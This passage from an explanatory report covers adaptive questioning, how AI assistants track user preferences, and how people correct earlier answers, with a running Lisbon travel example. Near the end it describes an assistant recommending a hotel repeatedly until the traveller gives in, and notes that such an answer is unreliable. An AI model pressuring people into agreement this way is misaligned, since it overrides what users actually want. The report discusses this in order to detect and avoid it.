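Changing the questions can do more than changing the scoring, because reweighting answers can't supply one the questioner never asked for. In testing, a-stratified selection saves the most discriminating items for later, when the program has a better estimate of the person's ability. In *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, Barrada, Mazuela and Olea describe it mainly as a security measure, because it stops the same few items from appearing in everyone's test. A-stratified selection also limits the damage from an early slip.

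The a-stratified method loses precision because it can leave too many of the best items unused, as Gu, Ling and Qu (2019) note in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*. They improved precision by drawing more items from the highly discriminating groups. In Rulison and Loken's simulations, the four-parameter model did slightly better than the a-stratified method. A travel assistant using the equivalent of a-stratification would start with questions that leave most options open and ask about budget later.

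The questioner can also begin with a fixed block of questions and adapt only afterwards. The table shows how this can help in the example with eight price bands, where the respondent's limit is in band 7 and the questioner assumes a 10% slip rate. The figures are the probability each method gives to the true band after seven questions. The fixed block is "above 2?", "above 4?" and "above 6?", and the remaining four questions are adaptive. The questioner in the last row allows for people repeating themselves.

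| Method | All answers honest | First answer to "above 4?" wrong | Every answer to "above 4?" wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive throughout | 99.5% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| Fixed list | 80.9% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Fixed opening block, then adaptive | 98.5% | 93.9% | 1.2% |
| Adaptive, allowing for repeated answers | 90.3% | 79.6% | 79.6% |

The opening block does best after a single slip because it includes "above 6?", which the fully adaptive questioner wouldn't have asked so soon after an answer that put the limit below 4. An honest yes contradicts that earlier answer, so the questioner checks it straight away. If nobody makes a mistake, the block does one percentage point worse than the fully adaptive questioner after seven questions. The gap is much larger after only three, because the questioner using the block has not yet started to adapt.

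The opening block barely helps someone who always gets "above 4?" wrong, because the questioner keeps treating each repetition as new evidence. The last method in the table assumes that a person who hears the same question again has a 50% chance of repeating their earlier answer regardless. A repeated "no" then favours the lower bands by a factor of only 1.7 instead of 9, while a changed answer still counts by a factor of 9. At the point where the adaptive questioner would return to "above 4?", the expected information under this method is only 0.16 bits from that question and 0.37 from "above 5?", so it asks "above 5?" and gets an honest yes. The drawback is lower confidence when every answer is honest.

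Asking an early question again later in different words works in the same way. It helps if the new wording makes the person think again. For example, "Would a noisy room spoil the trip?" may get a fresh answer, while "Is price still your priority?" gets the old one. But if an anchor has shifted the traveller's valuation itself, rewording a question about price will get the same anchored answer in different words.

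Multistage tests extend the idea of an opening block to the whole test. They give a fixed set of items, then use the total score to choose the next set. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of answering each of ten opening items correctly and needs six correct answers to reach the harder set. They have a 3% chance of getting the wrong set, or 9% if they are certain to miss one item. One mistake therefore rarely changes the questions that follow, but when it does, the person gets a whole set of unsuitable ones.

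Sideridis, Ghamdi and Zamil (2023), in *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing*, gave 627 people both a fixed 44-item maths test and a multistage version. They counted errors that conflict with item difficulty, such as missing an easy item after solving a hard one. In the most able group, the average count was 118 in the fixed test and 41 in the multistage one. But items of similar difficulty leave less room for such conflicts, and an index that adjusts for the number of possible conflicts fell only from 0.31 to 0.24. Scores were more precise for people of low and medium ability and less precise for the most able. The study had no test that adapts after every item, so it can't show whether adapting less often protects people from early mistakes.

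A questioner can also account for its uncertainty from the start by choosing the item that works best on average across all the abilities that are still plausible, rather than the best item for a single estimate of ability. According to *Effects of Practical Constraints on Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages*, such rules tended to do better for people with very low or very high ability in tests of fewer than ten items. The advantage was no longer clear once the program also had to cover set topics and avoid overusing items.

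Finally, the questioner can choose some questions without using its current estimate of the traveller's preferences. It might draw one in five at random from a list that includes hotels, noise and location, whatever the traveller said about budget. If it also predicts each of these answers in advance and is wrong more often than its estimate implies, that is a reason to doubt the estimate.

Asking random questions can make recommendations less accurate. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained small language models to imitate programs that asked simulated users to compare films and then recommended a new one. A model that learned from the most informative questions picked the user's favourite unseen film 35% of the time, compared with 18% for a model that learned from random questions. Choosing only a fifth of the questions at random should reduce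 accuracy much less than choosing them all that way.

### Keeping the probabilities outside the conversation

Language models that ask questions can use all of these methods, but only if something tracks the probabilities. BED-LLM does this with a program outside the conversation, though an error can make its filter permanently discard the right candidate.

In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) modified Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that eliminates candidates that conflict with an answer. Their version lowers those candidates' probability instead, by mixing the language model's answer probabilities with a uniform baseline. In 20 Questions, this change raised success from 60.4% to 90.1%, and the average game grew from 7.2 questions to 12.8. On murder mysteries with five suspects, it raised success only from 29% to 33%. The full CA-BED method, which also plans with graded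 probabilities instead of splitting the suspects into two groups, reached 46%.

The softened version also needed a looser stopping rule. When it had to reach complete certainty before stopping, it used nearly all 20 questions and did no better than when it stopped at 80%. The experiment included no deliberately false answers, so it mainly shows that softer updates help with ambiguous answers, though the same mechanism should also help with mistaken ones.

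A questioner that keeps separate probabilities can still get them wrong. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which uses language models to predict events, describes two precautions. The program hides its current probability from the model when the model judges new evidence, so that the old conclusion can't influence the judgement. It can also raise each likelihood to a power below 1 to avoid overcounting related evidence, but this weakens good evidence as much as repeated evidence. For yes-or-no answers with a 10% slip rate, a power of one half has exactly the same effect as assuming a slip rate of 25%.

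When there are too many possible preferences to list, the program can keep a few competing hypotheses about the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that can keep or drop its hypotheses each turn and propose new ones. A language model then scores each hypothesis against the whole conversation, so the agent can bring back one it dropped after a mistake when later answers support it.

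*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps five weighted hypotheses and updates them by how well each predicts which of several replies the user prefers. If two become nearly identical, the program merges them and adds a hypothesis about something the others don't cover. For example, if every hypothesis about our traveller concerned saving money, the program might replace one with a hypothesis about quiet. In a test on 28 people's recorded choices, the program predicted 58.8% correctly when it added a new hypothesis this way, compared with 56.0% when it only reworded the merged one.

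HyperTrace also skips the roughly half of messages that seem to contain no information about preferences. Without this filter, accuracy in the main test with 50 people fell from 61% to 51%, and the cost per turn rose from 2.8 to 4.1 cents. But the filter is meant to skip clarifications as well as greetings, so it could miss a user's explanation that an earlier answer was wrong. Shen and colleagues did not test this. Their program also learns from choices instead of asking its own questions.

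### Teaching a model to keep its own record

Running a separate program at every turn takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate a Bayesian questioner. Before each question, the trained model outputs its current estimates, such as how much the user cares about each feature of a film.

| Task | Before training | After training | Bayesian teacher |
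|---|---|---|---|
| Share of puzzles with all three hidden circuits correct | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| Position of the recommended film in the user's ranking (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Average attempts to guess a word | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing down beliefs helped most when the model had to infer something from the answers. A model that learned only which questions to ask found the user's favourite film 9% of the time, compared with 35% for the one that also wrote down its beliefs. Writing down beliefs made almost no difference for the circuits, where the answers themselves made up most of the solution.

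The record can also cause lock-in. In about 2% of the word games, the model crossed the correct word off its list and then repeated one guess until the game ended. The list had no probabilities to mark the deletion as doubtful, and none of the training examples included a recovery from such a mistake. A model trained on random questions never got stuck this way in the test games, but it was less likely to find the word within three attempts.

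The simulated respondents always answered correctly, so these results don't show how the model would handle mistaken answers. In the film task, the teacher allowed for error and so sometimes repeated a question, which wasted a turn because the answer never changed. Training a model on two of the tasks also didn't improve its performance on the third.

### Restarting from a clean record

If a language model relies too much on its own earlier guesses, a program can remove them and start again from what the user said. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes one such system, AC3. A separate model uses only the user's messages to write a description of what the user wants, then checks the assistant's earlier work against it. If it finds a problem, AC3 replaces the conversation with the description, a note of the work that seemed correct, and the user's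 latest message.

Restarting raised success from 56.1% to 75.7% on a full set of 107 database tasks whose details arrived gradually, and from 83% to 92% on 100 coding tasks. Merely summarising the conversation didn't help. Faithful summaries led to success rates of 48 to 53% on the database tasks, and none of the 340 summaries written without instructions to point out mistakes did so. Letting the model that writes the description see the assistant's replies removed most of the benefit. On a harder selection of maths problems, it cut success from 80% to 40%.

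Restarting can discard useful work. In simulated customer-service calls, the assistant's messages held the results of its checks, and deleting them all reduced the success rate to zero. The gentlest version of AC3 avoided this but scored 7 to 12 percentage points lower than keeping the whole conversation, a difference that was not statistically significant. A less drastic option would be to find the mistake and repair only that part. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that models struggle to correct themselves unaided but can often fix an error when told where it is.

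When an assistant that elicits preferences restarts, it must at least keep its questions, since answers like "yes" and "the second one" mean nothing without them. Restarting also can't remove a mistake the user made, because the mistake is in the user's own words. For the Lisbon trip, the new record would drop the assistant's list of hostels but still begin with "as cheap as possible".

When a user corrects an earlier answer, the questioner should replace the old answer in its record. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open models on two sets of factual questions, using simulated users who repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer and then withdrew it. Adding a retraction, an instruction to ignore the claim or a request to double-check each restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. A neutral summary did so in 11, a rebuilt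 record in 12, and removing the exchange in all 14.

These summaries worked better than those in the AC3 experiments, probably because they removed the user's insistence, whereas the AC3 summaries faithfully preserved the assistant's mistakes. The models were small, and a model may be able to answer a factual question correctly without the user's help. When a user corrects their budget, however, their message is the only evidence of the right figure, so a program must be sure the message is a correction before deleting the old answer.

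### Training for the same answer in any order

Companies could also train models to reach the same conclusion however the information arrives. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of a model. One copy is given the whole problem at once and stays fixed. The other receives the problem over several messages, with its own earlier replies still in the conversation, and then writes a final answer. At each word of that answer, training moves the second copy's probabilities closer to the first's.

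After training, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on maths problems that arrived in pieces rose from 65.9% to 82.5%. Its accuracy on complete problems stayed at 90.2%. The training used only maths, but the model's average on other tasks given in pieces also rose, from 36.9% to 49.8%. Prompting the original model to reset before answering raised its accuracy on maths problems given in pieces to 72.8%.

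The researchers also placed a wrong solution from the assistant before a complete maths problem. The original model's accuracy fell to 33.0%, while the trained model still got 89.3% right. When the wrong answer came as a hint from the user, the figures were 63.1% and 88.3%. Ignoring a wrong hint is sensible in maths, where the problem determines the answer, but a user's statement about their own budget is the evidence the model has to work from. This training can make a model treat the same statements consistently in any order, but it can't help the model recognise that one of them was a slip. Lin and colleagues also did not train the model to ask better questions.

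### What can reduce an anchor

The methods for cleaning up the model's record don't remove an anchor from the user's mind. If the assistant has mentioned a $200 room, the program can delete that message from the model's context, but the traveller has already read it. As in the valuation surveys, asking more questions about price doesn't help, and varying the opening price between users can at best correct the group's average.

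Random opening prices do have another use, because comparing many users can reveal how strong the pull usually is. The questioner could then correct each person's estimate. In Herriges and Shogren's model, a valuation W̃ given after an opening price b, with a pull of α, corresponds to an original valuation of

W = (W̃ − αb) / (1 − α)

With an opening price of $50 and a pull of 0.36, this formula turns the traveller's anchored valuation of $82 back into $100. But dividing by 0.64 also makes any random error 56% larger. If this traveller's pull was only 0.1, the anchored valuation would have been $95, and the correction would turn it into $120, which is $20 off instead of $5. Because the pull varies so much between studies and groups of people, a correction based on the average could easily make an individual's estimate worse.

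It is safer not to introduce an anchor. The assistant can ask what the traveller usually spends before it mentions any price, although the traveller's own first figure can still influence later ones. It can also ask for a range, so that someone with only a rough idea of their budget doesn't have to settle on one number.

A different kind of question may also get around an anchor. In the noise experiments, the anchor changed the prices people gave but not their rankings. *GUIDE* can combine comparisons, general rules, free-text answers and questions about new considerations in a single set of probabilities, so its designers could use one kind of answer to check another. The travel assistant could show three real hotels with their prices and ask the traveller to rank them. But the displayed prices might become anchors themselves, and the ranking wouldn't show how much more the traveller would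 pay for the hotel they prefer.

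## How can a person correct an earlier answer?

A person can correct an earlier answer if they notice the mistake, the questioner replaces the old answer instead of adding the new one to it, and there are still questions left to ask. Noticing the mistake may be the hardest part. When researchers showed people their own conflicting choices, people changed something in roughly half to two thirds of cases. But in a 2026 experiment with an AI assistant, people who had answered its questions were more likely to accept its recommendations unchanged, including ones with mistakes.

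### Changing answers in an adaptive test

Paper tests let people go back and change their answers. Adaptive tests usually haven't allowed this, because the program chose the later items using the old answers. Suppose an able student misses an item, gets easier ones, and then goes back and corrects the mistake. The items in between were too easy for this student, so they provide less information about the student's ability than harder ones could have. Someone who notices that the next item is easier might also guess that their last answer was wrong and change it.

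*Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (Wang, Fellouris and Chang, 2015) says that no adaptive test then in operation let test-takers revise their answers. This conflicts with *CAT and Test-Wiseness* (Gershon and Bergstrom, 1995), which says that some high-stakes tests already did. Forbidding revision makes test-takers anxious and stops them from fixing careless errors, and some testing programmes abandoned adaptive tests because of it.

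Wang and colleagues designed a test that lets people change an answer at any time. It uses multiple-choice items with at least three options and a model that gives each option its own probability. For a person of ability θ, the probability of choosing option k is

P(k) = e^(a(k)θ + c(k)) / Σ e^(a(h)θ + c(h))

where the sum runs over all the options h, a(k) controls how the option's appeal changes with ability, and c(k) is its general appeal. When someone changes an answer, the model assumes that they choose among the options they haven't tried yet, in the same proportions as before. The ability estimate uses both the first answer and the new one.

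Suppose an able person has a 90% chance of choosing the right option, an 8% chance of choosing a tempting wrong one and a 2% chance of choosing a silly one. For a weak person the chances are 20%, 40% and 40%. The weak person is 20 times as likely to choose the silly option, and about 7 times as likely to choose it and then switch to the right one. The correction therefore earns partial credit, but the first answer still counts against the person. This is reasonable if they didn't know the answer at first, but harsh if they clicked the wrong button. The design needs three options because with only two, a person who changes their answer has just one option left, so the new answer carries no information.

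Wang and colleagues proved that the estimate converges on the person's true ability as the number of items grows, whichever items the program picks and however the person revises their answers. If the program always picks the most informative item and the person revises only a small share of their answers, the estimate eventually becomes as precise as in an ordinary adaptive test. Both results assume that revised answers follow the model.

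They also simulated tests of 50 three-option items. With an average of 26 revisions, the typical error was 0.3% to 9% lower than in an ordinary adaptive test at all seven ability levels. With an average of four revisions, it was slightly higher at two levels. The simulated people chose items to revise at random and drew their new answers from the model. The improvement came from having more answers to analyse, so the simulation doesn't show how well people find and fix their own slips. A later paper by the same researchers, *Statistical Foundations for Computerized Adaptive Testing with Response Revision* (2019), extends the method to models that score answers only as right or wrong.

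Wang, Xiao and Cohen (2020), in *Adaptive Weight Estimation of Latent Ability*, weight each answer a person gives to an item by how well it fits their answers to the other items. If an able person clicks the wrong button and then corrects the mistake, the wrong answer fits badly and should get little weight. On data from a large multistage test, this method gave more information about people's ability than using only their last answers.

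This method could backfire with preferences, as the robust estimators could. The Lisbon traveller's answers about hostels and night buses might fit "as cheap as possible" better than they fit the correction, and the method would then favour the mistaken answer.

### Failing on purpose

Revision could also make cheating easier. Someone could deliberately fail the first items, get easy ones in return, then go back and correct the early answers. Gershon and Bergstrom examined an extreme version in which a person deliberately fails all 30 items of a test and corrects every answer just before the end.

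They measured the result in logits, which are units of the natural logarithm of the odds. Someone whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of answering correctly, or a 73% chance. The trick gained people at most about 0.2 logits, which would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 55%. Only people of lower ability could gain. Very able people always lost, because a perfect score on easy items isn't strong evidence of high ability. Anyone who left the test without making the corrections could lose eight logits or more.

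Even those who could gain usually lost, because one slip among the corrected answers put their score below their true ability. A slip lowers the estimate more when the items are easy. On 30 well-matched items without guessing, one slip lowers it by only about 0.13 logits. If the items are so easy that the person would otherwise get 29 right, one slip lowers it by 0.73 logits.

A traveller has little reason to trick their assistant, but someone who corrects an honest mistake late in a conversation is in a similar position to the person who failed on purpose, because the assistant chose most of its questions to suit someone with different preferences.

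### What the questioner must do after a correction

The simplest way to handle a correction is to add it to the record as one more answer, but the mistaken answer then still affects the estimate. In the example with two types of traveller, after hearing "cheap" and then the opposite answer, the assistant still assigns a 36% probability to the traveller being thrifty. If it deletes "cheap" and recalculates with only the new answer, the probability is 11%.

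The example with eight price bands shows how this affects later questions. The respondent's limit is in band 7, but they wrongly said no to "above 4?" and then answered "above 2?" and "above 3?" honestly. Suppose they notice the mistake and change the first answer to yes. The questioner still assumes a 10% slip rate.

| Situation | Correction added to the record | Old answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
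| Probability above 4 after the correction | 77.9% | 96.9% |
| Probability of band 7 after the correction | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Next question | "above 5?" | "above 6?" |
| Probability of band 7 after two more honest answers | 46.8% | 74.2% |

Replacing the answer helps a little at once and much more after two further questions, because the questioner no longer uses one of them to ask about something the correction already covered. If the conversation ends right after the correction, the true band has a probability of only 24% in the table. An assistant that can ask ten questions could therefore invite corrections after the seventh or eighth instead of at the end.

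The questioner should also reconsider the questions it skipped. After the person answered "as cheap as possible", it gave a low score to a question about paying more for a quiet room because the answer seemed predictable. Once the budget answer changes, the questioner has to score that question and all the others again. A program that keeps a full list of questions can do this automatically. A language model that writes its next question from the transcript has no such list, and the transcript contains many messages about hostels but none about noise.

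Most of the other answers can stay, but some are now weaker evidence of what the traveller wants. If the traveller said they would prefer a hostel to a shared flat, that is still true, but it no longer suggests that they want either of these cheap options.

The program must also undo whatever it built on the old answer. If BED-LLM replaced the wrong answer about Frida Kahlo's sex, she would pass its filter the next time the model listed her. Draft itineraries and notes saved for later sessions need updating too. A note that reads "wants the cheapest option" will remain after the correction unless the program has recorded which answer it came from.

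### Showing people where their answers conflict

Someone has to spot a mistake before it can be corrected, and only the traveller can say whether "as cheap as possible" was wrong. One way to help is to show people two of their answers that conflict and ask what they want to do about it. Economists have tried this with choices between gambles.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules from decision theory. Under one rule, someone who chooses A from A, B and C should also choose A from A and B. With real money at stake, participants could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves, and they picked the rules about 85% of the time. They then chose between gambles, and those who had picked a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

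When a participant's choices broke a rule they had picked, the researchers showed them the conflict. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Across 468 such conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%.

Some of these people may have changed their choices because they felt they should follow a rule on the screen. To check this, the researchers included the opposite of each rule, such as one under which preferring A to B and B to C means preferring C to A. Participants picked these absurd rules only about a tenth of the time. When their choices conflicted with an absurd rule they had picked, they changed the choices to fit it in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. The 20% is only a rough measure of this pressure to follow rules, because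 people who pick an absurd rule are unusual, but it suggests that the pressure can't explain most of the 47%.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports a similar experiment in which 596 Cornell University students made hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The researchers showed the students pairs of their own choices and asked whether it made sense for the two to match or differ. About half of the pairs were already consistent, so the researchers could measure how often people change an answer just because they are asked about it.

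The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised inconsistent choices 46.0% of the time and consistent ones 1.9% of the time. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. The estimated random error in students' choices fell by 70%, and their choices showed no clear overall shift towards more or less risk, although those estimates were noisy. We would expect this pattern if students were mostly correcting slips, since pressure towards a "sensible" answer would probably have moved them all the same way.

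Later studies disagree about how many of these conflicts are mistakes. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the real ones look better by comparison. They let people revisit every choice and displayed the gambles so that it was easier to see why someone might break a rule. For example, one gamble was slightly better overall but paid nothing in a case where the other paid €30, so a person who hates regret might prefer the worse gamble. Of the violations the researchers could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

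Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. They suggest this may be because people don't recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

An assistant that notices a conflict between two answers shouldn't decide by itself which one was wrong. Suppose a traveller asked for the cheapest option but then chose a quiet hotel at $110 over a hostel at $40. The traveller may have given the budget answer by mistake or misread the hotel price. Both answers could also be right, if the traveller wants to save money on everything except sleep. The assistant can show the two answers together and offer all three explanations, with none selected in advance.

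An AI system should limit how often it asks people to resolve conflicts in their answers. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that gave people more conflicts to resolve, they left 33% unresolved the first time they saw a conflict with a given rule and 65% the last time.

### Summaries, confirmations and examples

An early mistake may never produce a visible conflict if the assistant then asks only about cheap options. The assistant could expose such a mistake by giving the traveller an editable written summary of what it has inferred. The summary would be most useful if it separated the traveller's words from the assistant's conclusions and listed what the assistant hadn't asked about. If it read "You said: as cheap as possible. Assumed: hostels are fine. Not asked: noise", the traveller could revise the request, reject the assumption about hostels or add a preference about noise.

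An edit has to change the program's stored record as well as the text the person sees. If the traveller deletes "hostels are fine" but the program keeps "as cheap as possible", it may again conclude that hostels are fine the next time it recalculates. The program also needs to find out which other preferences the edit changes, because someone who dislikes hostels may still have a small budget.

The assistant can instead ask the traveller to confirm a single answer. This takes less reading, but it uses a turn and may reveal nothing new. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) counted a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions as confirmations of things the user had already made clear. In one conversation about films, the model asked whether each of several stated preferences was a strict requirement.

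The simulated users in that study never made mistakes or changed their minds, so confirming their answers could hardly help. With a real person, it could be worth asking how strict a preference is. For example, "Is the lowest price essential, or would you pay more for a better room?" gives the traveller an easy way to take back a careless answer.

Saracay and colleagues focus more on people who haven't formed a preference yet. They group a product's features by what a person needs before they can say what they want. A question is enough for some features, such as price, but for others the person needs to see examples or get an explanation. In a study with 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They could then state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they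 had asked for an explanation.

The researchers then tested five language models with simulated shoppers who needed this kind of help. After up to five turns, a model recommended five items and the shopper picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to the right item 94.3% of the time when given all the preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. No model exceeded 56% in conversation for any type of product, though newer models have since come out. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they failed partly because they didn't offer explanations unprompted and often left out details of the items that might have brought a new preference to mind. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

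Examples can also reveal an early mistake. A traveller who has never stayed in a hostel may say that one would be fine without knowing what that means, then see a photograph of an eight-bed dormitory and realise that it wouldn't. The assistant has to show an option that the first answer seemed to rule out, such as a quiet hotel next to the hostel, because otherwise the traveller can only choose among dormitories.

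### Does approving a summary create a new anchor?

People may approve a summary simply because they are shown it. If the summary is wrong, their approval will make the assistant more confident in it. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that approving it may make the traveller more confident too.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. The researchers gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, each with three firm requirements. The assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation, and gave the rest a recommendation without asking any. In two of each person's three tasks, the recommendation broke one of the requirements. For example, a person who needed a lock within a week and said they would install it themselves might get a self-installation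 plan with delivery in two weeks.

| Measure | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, no mistake | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, one mistake | 39% | 52% |

Some of this is a real benefit, because recommendations that followed people's answers probably suited them better. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of tasks to 11%. But people who had answered questions also accepted more recommendations that broke a requirement. They felt the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its work, although their general trust in it was no higher.

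The effect was strongest for topics the assistant had asked about. When a recommendation had a mistake on one of those topics, participants accepted it 60% of the time and pointed out the mistake 23% of the time. When the mistake was on the topic the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted the recommendation 43% of the time and pointed out the mistake 37% of the time. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because people considered the topic settled or because the text matched the preference they had just stated.

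Suppose there is a 30% chance that a recommendation contains a mistake on a topic the assistant has asked about. Since people accept 60% of recommendations with such a mistake and 76% of correct ones, an approval lowers the chance of a mistake only to about 25%. A specific objection is much stronger evidence, because participants complained about a mistake that wasn't there in only about 1% of tasks. An assistant should therefore take edits seriously and treat approval as weak evidence, especially when the person approves quickly.

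The experiment is limited as evidence about summaries because participants were checking recommendations against requirements the researchers had given them, and the assistant had recorded their preferences correctly. People might be better at spotting a false statement about themselves. The placebo result from Benjamin and colleagues doesn't settle this either. People left consistent choices alone 98% of the time, but they could see their old choices on the screen, so they may have been sure of them or may have just gone along with them.

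Researchers could test this directly by changing one line of each person's summary at random, then measuring how often people correct it and whether those who don't correct it go on to give different answers. Until then, it seems safer to get a fresh answer before showing the old one. For example, the assistant could ask what a traveller would pay for a quiet room before pointing out that they had earlier asked for the cheapest option. It could also ask the traveller to choose between two summaries, one with the early answer and one without it, so that agreeing isn't the easiest response.

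### Slips, changes of mind and pressure

A person who changes an answer may be correcting a slip, may have changed their mind, or may be giving in to the assistant. The transcript might contain the same sentence in all three cases, such as "Actually, a hotel would be better", but the assistant should respond differently to each.

If the first answer was a slip, the assistant can delete it and keep the traveller's other answers. If the traveller changed their mind, the reason for the change may affect other answers too. Someone who now wants a hotel because their mother is coming along may also have new views about night buses and steep hills. The assistant should ask what has changed and check the answers that depend on it. The old answer was true when the traveller gave it and may still hold for trips they take alone, so the assistant may need to keep it.

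If the traveller is giving in, the new answer is the unreliable one. A traveller who agrees to a hotel after the assistant has recommended it three times and explained why hostels are a false economy may only be tired of arguing. Replacing the old answer would then remove the better evidence. A well-meant warning that two answers conflict could have the same effect, as when some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices to fit an absurd rule.

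The assistant can look at what came just before the change. A correction that the traveller raises unprompted is unlikely to come from pressure. One that follows a new fact, such as the actual price of a room, is more likely to be a change of mind. One that follows repeated suggestions from the assistant deserves less weight. But good arguments also change people's minds, so the order of events can't prove whether a correction came from pressure.

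Asking the person is often easier. The question "Did I get that wrong, or has something changed?" takes one turn and separates a slip from a change of mind, though a person who has given in to the assistant may not say so. For an expensive or irreversible choice, the assistant could keep both answers for now and ask again later in neutral terms, without repeating its recommendation. If the traveller chooses the hostel again once the assistant stops arguing for the hotel, the first answer was probably right.
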